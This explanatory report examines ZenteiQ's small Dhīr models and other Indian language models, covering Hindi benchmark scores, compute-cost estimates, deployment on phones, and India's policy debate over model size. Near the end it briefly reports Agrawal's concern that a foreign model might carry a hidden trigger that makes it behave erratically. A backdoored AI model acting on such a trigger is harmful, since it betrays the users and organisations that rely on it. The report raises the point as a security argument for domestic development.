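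Hindi scores for older small models show how much performance can vary. Belebele gives the model a short passage and a question with four possible answers. MMLU Hindi asks for knowledge without a passage. The figures below come from Wizwand's *Reading Comprehension on Belebele Hindi* and Wizwand's *Multitask Language Understanding on MMLU Hindi (Accuracy)*, two collections of published results:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Belebele Hindi | MMLU Hindi |
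|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 8 | 74 | 52 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 71 | 48 |
| Sarvam-1 | 2 | 59 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8 | 53 | 38 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 3 | 45 | 37 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 3 | 41 | 34 |

Sarvam-1, built for Indian languages, does better than Llama-3.1 8B with a quarter of the parameters. Its 6-point lead on Belebele's 900 Hindi questions is about 2.6 standard errors. But Qwen3 4B, a general model, scores well above both. A focus on Indian languages can make up for having far fewer parameters, but a strong general model may still do better.

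Soket AI's results on MILU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in Indian languages, are similarly surprising. EKA-1 scored 49.9 per cent and the Indian model Sarvam-30B scored 48.3, while the non-Indian models Muse-Glimmer and Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored 72.6 and 69.6.

The results are more encouraging for answering questions from documents. Every model in the Hindi table scored higher when the test supplied a passage, and EKA-1 scored 86.0 per cent on XQuAD-IN, a test of questions about passages in Indian languages. The tests differ in difficulty, and a language model marked the XQuAD-IN answers, so the gaps don't measure the benefit of a passage exactly, but they are consistent with ZenteiQ's advice to give Dhīr reference material. Supplying a passage doesn't make every model reliable, since Sarvam-30B scored only 62.6 per cent on XQuAD-IN.

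ZenteiQ should publish a separate score for each language because an average can hide a poor result in one of them. If a model scored 60 per cent in nine languages and 25 per cent in the tenth, its average would still be 56.5 per cent, even though random guessing would score about 25 per cent on a test with four options.

Without waiting for ZenteiQ's figures, an organisation could take 200 questions from its own documents, have fluent speakers prepare them in English and Kannada, and test the four-bit file on both sets. If Dhīr answered 80 per cent correctly, the standard error for each language would be about 2.8 percentage points. Because both sets contain the same questions, the organisation could also count how many Dhīr answers correctly in English but not in Kannada, and read those answers to find out why.

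## Why ZenteiQ chose small models

ZenteiQ promotes the Dhīr models mainly for where they can run. Its chief executive, Sashikumaar Ganesan, told IANS that they work on computing platforms including GPUs and TPUs, and on mobile phones without a cloud connection. Users can therefore keep their data on their own devices, which he said improves privacy, security and accessibility. The company's product page also lists offline use on local devices among the models' purposes, according to Makhana Mornings. In these remarks, Ganesan described advantages of the finished models but didn't explain how ZenteiQ settled on two and five billion parameters.

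Speaking for the government at the launch, S. Krishnan of the IT ministry said home-grown models would strengthen India's strategic autonomy and give the country more models suited to its own needs, according to webindia123. He also expected models that run on isolated computers to bring AI into more enterprises, and smaller models to improve productivity and efficiency in many applications.

The government is also backing larger models. Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of IndiaAI, said the releases range from "lightweight solutions optimized for everyday devices" to "robust powerhouses" for complex business use. The IndiaAI Mission led a $27 million funding round for Soket AI, the developer of EKA-1, according to Evertiq's *Soket AI raises $27M seed round to build frontier AI from India* (2026).

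### Which of these reasons require a small model

A model has to be small to run on a phone. EKA-1's 26.3 billion parameters would take up at least 13 GB at four bits each, more than the memory of a 12 GB phone, while Dhīr 2B's file is 1.21 GB.

Stronger compression loosens this limit somewhat. PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* describes a 27-billion-parameter model in which each parameter has one of three values, such as −1, 0 or 1, before scaling. The model takes up only 5.9 GB, or about 1.75 bits per parameter, so it might fit on a 12 GB phone, but not on a cheap one with 4 GB. It would also be slow. An older phone, which we estimated earlier can read 18 GB per second, would have to fetch the whole file for each token. That would limit the model to about three tokens per second, compared with about 15 for Dhīr 2B.

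Privacy and isolation don't require a small model, because an organisation can keep its data on any machine it controls. The clearest example is EKA-1, which Soket AI offers for a company's own premises, private clouds and air-gapped systems. Soket AI is developing it for banking, financial services, cybersecurity, defence, information technology and legal services. It covers more than 100 languages, including programming languages and all 22 languages that India's constitution lists for official recognition. Soket AI designed it for mathematics, code and "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a task in many steps and can run the code it writes.

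EKA-1 suits a server or a powerful workstation. Its weights need about 53 GB at 16 bits per parameter. It is fast because only 3.6 billion parameters are active, and its Mamba-2 layers save memory when a task produces a long record of steps. A bank could run it on site with no outside connection.

Such a bank might not need GPUs. In Shaastra's *More for less* (2026), Hrishikesh Dewan, co-founder of the Indian company Ziroh Labs, says its Kompact AI software can run models of up to 32 billion parameters on ordinary processors for fewer than 100 simultaneous users. EKA-1 is within that size limit, though the software would need to support its unusual layers.

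Poor connectivity is a reason to choose small models only when the available hardware is also modest. A health worker in a village may have only a phone, but a factory with an unreliable connection may have a server that can run a larger model.

A small model needs only one inexpensive chip, which widens the choice of machines it can run on. Size has little to do with the choice between GPUs and TPUs, since both can run much larger models.

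National autonomy is a reason to build models in India, whatever their size. Ganesan argues in Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026) that companies release open-weight models because doing so helps their own ecosystems, and that they may eventually stop sharing them. The concern became more pressing in June 2026, when the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos and Fable models. Shaastra's *Why AI is thinking small* (2026) reports that the order set off a debate in India, in which some people argued for small domestic models instead of depending on a few foreign companies.

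A government can cut off access to a model that runs on a company's servers, but an open-weight model keeps working once downloaded, so its users would lose only future versions. Training from scratch protects India against that loss if its developers can keep producing competitive models, which may eventually require large ones. ZenteiQ plans 9B and 35B models, followed by some with a trillion parameters.

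### The cost of training and the cost of use

Small models also have an economic advantage that neither Ganesan nor Krishnan mentioned at the launch. Adding the earlier estimates for training and use gives the total for a dense model with N parameters and D training tokens, if its users together process T tokens over its lifetime:

total compute ≈ 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

A model with fewer parameters needs less compute to process each token. The developer can recover some of the lost quality by training it on more data, which requires extra compute only once, during training.

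In 2022, researchers at Google's DeepMind found that a fixed amount of training computation gave the best predictions when a model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. This rule was influential, but it minimised only the computation used in training, and developers have since used far more tokens per parameter. EKA-1's 7.5 trillion training tokens come to about 285 per parameter, and Trinity Nano's 10 trillion to nearly 1,700.

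To compare sizes fairly, one has to know how much extra text makes up for a smaller model. Epoch AI, a research group, refitted DeepMind's data in 2024. In its formula, the part of the loss that a developer can reduce is about

482 / N^0.3478 + 2085 / D^0.3658

The first term falls as the model grows, and the second as the text grows. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the size that ZenteiQ planned in 2025, the old rule gives 160 billion tokens. The two terms are then 0.173 and 0.166, which add up to about 0.34. The table shows how much text smaller dense models would need to reach the same value:

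| Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Operations to train | Operations per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.16 | 20 | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 16 billion |
| 5 | 0.28 | 56 | 8.4 × 10²¹ | 10 billion |
| 2 | 2.73 | 1,370 | 3.3 × 10²² | 4 billion |

The 5-billion-parameter model costs 9 per cent more to train than the 8-billion one, but 37.5 per cent less to use. It makes up the extra training cost after processing 120 billion tokens. If a million people each processed 1,000 tokens a day, that would take four months. The 2-billion model costs over four times as much to train as the 8-billion one and would have to process about 2.1 trillion tokens to break even, which would take nearly six years at the same rate. By then a better model would almost certainly have replaced it.

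So making a model somewhat smaller can be worthwhile, but the returns diminish quickly. The figures are only a rough guide for Dhīr, because they describe dense models and the last row lies far outside the old rule. Two models with the same loss can also differ in how well they write code or solve physics problems.

When a model runs on a phone, the user supplies the chip and electricity, so the developer pays practically nothing per token. Akshat Prakash, founder of the speech-translation company CAMB.AI, makes this argument in Shaastra's *When small is big* (2025). He says serving a large model to a billion people would bankrupt him, but he could distribute a small one "like any other app". CAMB.AI's models have 80 million parameters and take up about 300 MB.

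Organisations that run models on servers pay for each token, and the bills can be large. According to Shaastra, Uber used up its 2026 AI budget within four months, mostly because of coding assistants, and then capped each employee's use. A cheaper model would help such a company only if paying engineers to correct its code didn't use up the savings.

### Whether limited computing decided the size

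A fixed government allocation of computing may have given ZenteiQ another reason to start small. ZenteiQ has not publicly cited limited computing as a reason, so this is an inference, based mainly on its switch from the planned 8-billion-parameter model to two smaller ones.

The cost of the final training run probably doesn't explain the change. At ₹65 per GPU-hour, the ₹75 crore that Ganguly reported for ZenteiQ's first year would pay for about 11.5 million hours. If each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the round figure used earlier, the total would be about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Training a dense 8-billion-parameter model on as much text as EKA-1 would take

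6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 7.5 × 10¹² = 3.6 × 10²³ operations

This is less than 2 per cent of the total. ZenteiQ may have received less computing than planned or paid more per hour, but even a tenth of the total would have been enough for the run.

Time, data and staff are more likely constraints. Chips that generate training text can't train a model at the same time, and Shaastra reported in July that Ganesan's team had 33 people. A small model also finishes training sooner, so a new team can find faults in its training text and software before it commits months of computing to a larger run. ZenteiQ plans to build bigger models, so it may have chosen 2B and 5B partly as practice.

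### What a small model gives up

A model with fewer parameters can store fewer facts, as MiniCPM5-2B's poor results on general knowledge suggest, but a user can often supply the missing facts in a document.

Long technical tasks are a harder problem, because an error at one step can make every later step wrong. Ganesan gives an example from his plans for BrahmAI, a scientific model that ZenteiQ intends to release in early 2027. (Its relation to the Dhīr family is unclear.) An engineer designing a battery might consider ten scenarios with different materials and charging times, and run at least ten simulations for each. Ganesan wants the engineer to be able to ask for the temperature distribution in all ten scenarios, then wait five or ten minutes while the model chooses the simulations, runs them, compares the results and draws conclusions.

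That makes at least 100 simulations. If a model had a 99 per cent chance of setting up each one correctly, and its errors were independent, its chance of getting all 100 right would be 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent. At 95 per cent per simulation, that chance falls to 0.6 per cent. Automatic checks could catch some errors, for example by flagging results that violate conservation of energy. But a model that seems only slightly less accurate on short questions can be far less useful for a job like this.

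The strongest models of late 2026, which run in data centres, are far better than small models at long scientific and coding tasks. A small model from the same year may write a useful function or explain an equation, but it is likely to fail much more often than they do at planning and completing a large simulation project.

Manindra Agrawal, director of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kanpur, gives cybersecurity as another example. In ThePrint's *Do countries need to look at an ‘F-minus’ strategy* (2026), he says that large models can find vulnerabilities and small ones can't. He doesn't cite a test, and "can't" may be too strong for simple, familiar flaws. But finding a new weakness often means following how data moves through many files, and small models do badly at long tasks like this. Krishnan included cybersecurity among the uses of the models released in November. That use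 is more plausible for EKA-1, which Soket AI is developing for cybersecurity, than for Dhīr 2B on a phone.

### How narrow tasks and further training reduce the gap

Supporters of small models reply that many jobs are short and repetitive. Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA argued in 2025 that using a large model for every step of an agent's work wastes computing power, as ThePrint reports. They proposed mixed systems, in which small models do the routine steps and large ones remain available for the rest. Their argument is mainly about efficiency and doesn't imply that a small model can do the hardest steps.

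Dheeyantra's *Dhee-Pravega* is an Indian example of a model for routine steps. It takes a message in any of 13 Indian languages and a list of functions that the surrounding software can perform, then chooses the function that fits the message. If a worker typed "What is the pressure in press 4?" in Tamil, the model might call a function named `read_pressure` with the number 4. The pressure reading comes from the sensor, so the model doesn't need to remember anything about the press.

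Giving a model documents also reduces how much it has to recall, but this helps less when the answer depends on combining many passages or on a long calculation.

Further training can make up some of the remaining difference. OpenBMB used 16 specialist models as teachers when it trained MiniCPM5-2B, according to *MiniCPM5-2B* (Cornelißen, 2026). In its method, on-policy distillation, the small model writes its own answers. The teachers then calculate their own probabilities for the next token at each point, and training moves the small model's probabilities towards theirs. This corrects the mistakes that the small model actually makes, which might never come up in a fixed set of good answers. OpenBMB reports that MiniCPM5-2B averaged 53.9 over 34 benchmarks, compared with 51.1 for the best of the other models it tested.

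MiniCPM5-2B's 2.8-point lead over similar models is useful, but it doesn't show how close it comes to a large model. Further training can also favour some abilities over others, as it did with Noema-2B.

Zyphra, which trained ZAYA1-8B to reason at length, has made the most ambitious claim. In May 2026 it said the model's benchmark results were competitive with those of GPT-5-High, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to ProPakistani's *Small On-Device AI Model Beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5* (2026). All three were among the leading models of 2025. If the claim holds beyond the benchmarks Zyphra chose, small models can catch up with older large ones fairly quickly in some kinds of reasoning. But the leading models have improved since then, and ZAYA1-8B has about four times as many parameters to store as Dhīr 2B.

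### The argument over model size in India

Indian officials often defend small models by saying they cost less. The government's annual Economic Survey, published in January 2026, cites limits on capital, computing, energy and infrastructure. Its chapter on AI, *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, calls pursuing scale for its own sake "neither efficient nor necessary" and recommends separate approaches for different sectors.

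This supports ZenteiQ's decision to build small models more than its decision to train them from scratch. Entrepreneur India's *Economic Survey 2025-26 Outlines India’s Approach to AI and the Way Forward* reports that the survey also calls a strategy centred on foundation models "challenging" because of India's constraints. Adapting an existing open-weight model would usually be cheaper.

People use "small" for very different sizes. Shaastra puts the usual limit at 40 billion parameters, which would make EKA-1 a small model. In January 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said that models with 20 to 50 billion parameters could handle nearly 95 per cent of uses, according to Business Standard's *India is in top tier of AI economies, not second rung* (2026). The bottom of that range is four times the size of Dhīr 5B and ten times that of Dhīr 2B. News On AIR's *Future of AI will be shaped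 by smaller, efficient models* (2026) reports a different claim by Vaishnaw, that small models already do nearly 95 per cent of the world's AI work. Neither report gives a basis for the figure, and neither claim is evidence for models small enough to run on a phone.

Prachetas Bhatnagar of the Tony Blair Institute offers a more useful test. Under his "F-minus" strategy, described in ThePrint, a government determines the minimum capability a task needs, then optimises for cost, reliability, language and ease of auditing. A tax office, for example, would test Dhīr on its own forms and queries, and use a larger model if Dhīr fell short.

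Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at IIT Bombay, favours models that each specialise in one subject, one task and one language, such as answering farmers' questions in Kannada. He told Shaastra that several of these models could exchange information and together give the impression of a large model. The Dhīr models don't fit this description very well, because each covers eleven languages and many uses. Their open weights allow an organisation to specialise them through further training, but the organisation would have to do that work itself.

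V. Kamakoti, director of IIT Madras, argues for small models that are "useful over fancy" in StratNews Global's *In AI, India Focusing On Small Models With Big Impact*. He says they can do everyday work more accurately and without GPUs. He recalls that earlier large models gave wrong answers to questions from India's engineering entrance exam instead of declining to answer. This is a reasonable criticism of language models, but making a model smaller doesn't teach it to decline questions it can't answer.

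Others want India to build models of several sizes. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who leads the government-funded BharatGen project, told The Federal that the project is working towards models with one trillion parameters, which he called its mandate under the IndiaAI Mission. BharatGen began with a 2.9-billion-parameter model and later built one with 17 billion. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes the first. Manabendra Saharia of IIT Delhi rejects the idea that India must either compete with the largest models or merely adapt foreign ones. His group has developed a 300-million-parameter model for Indian satellite and map data and is trying to scale it to 3 billion.

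Agrawal also wants India to develop both large and small models, because a foreign model might contain a hidden trigger that makes it behave erratically. He told ThePrint that India's small models are still in pilot use and have not yet been deployed at scale.
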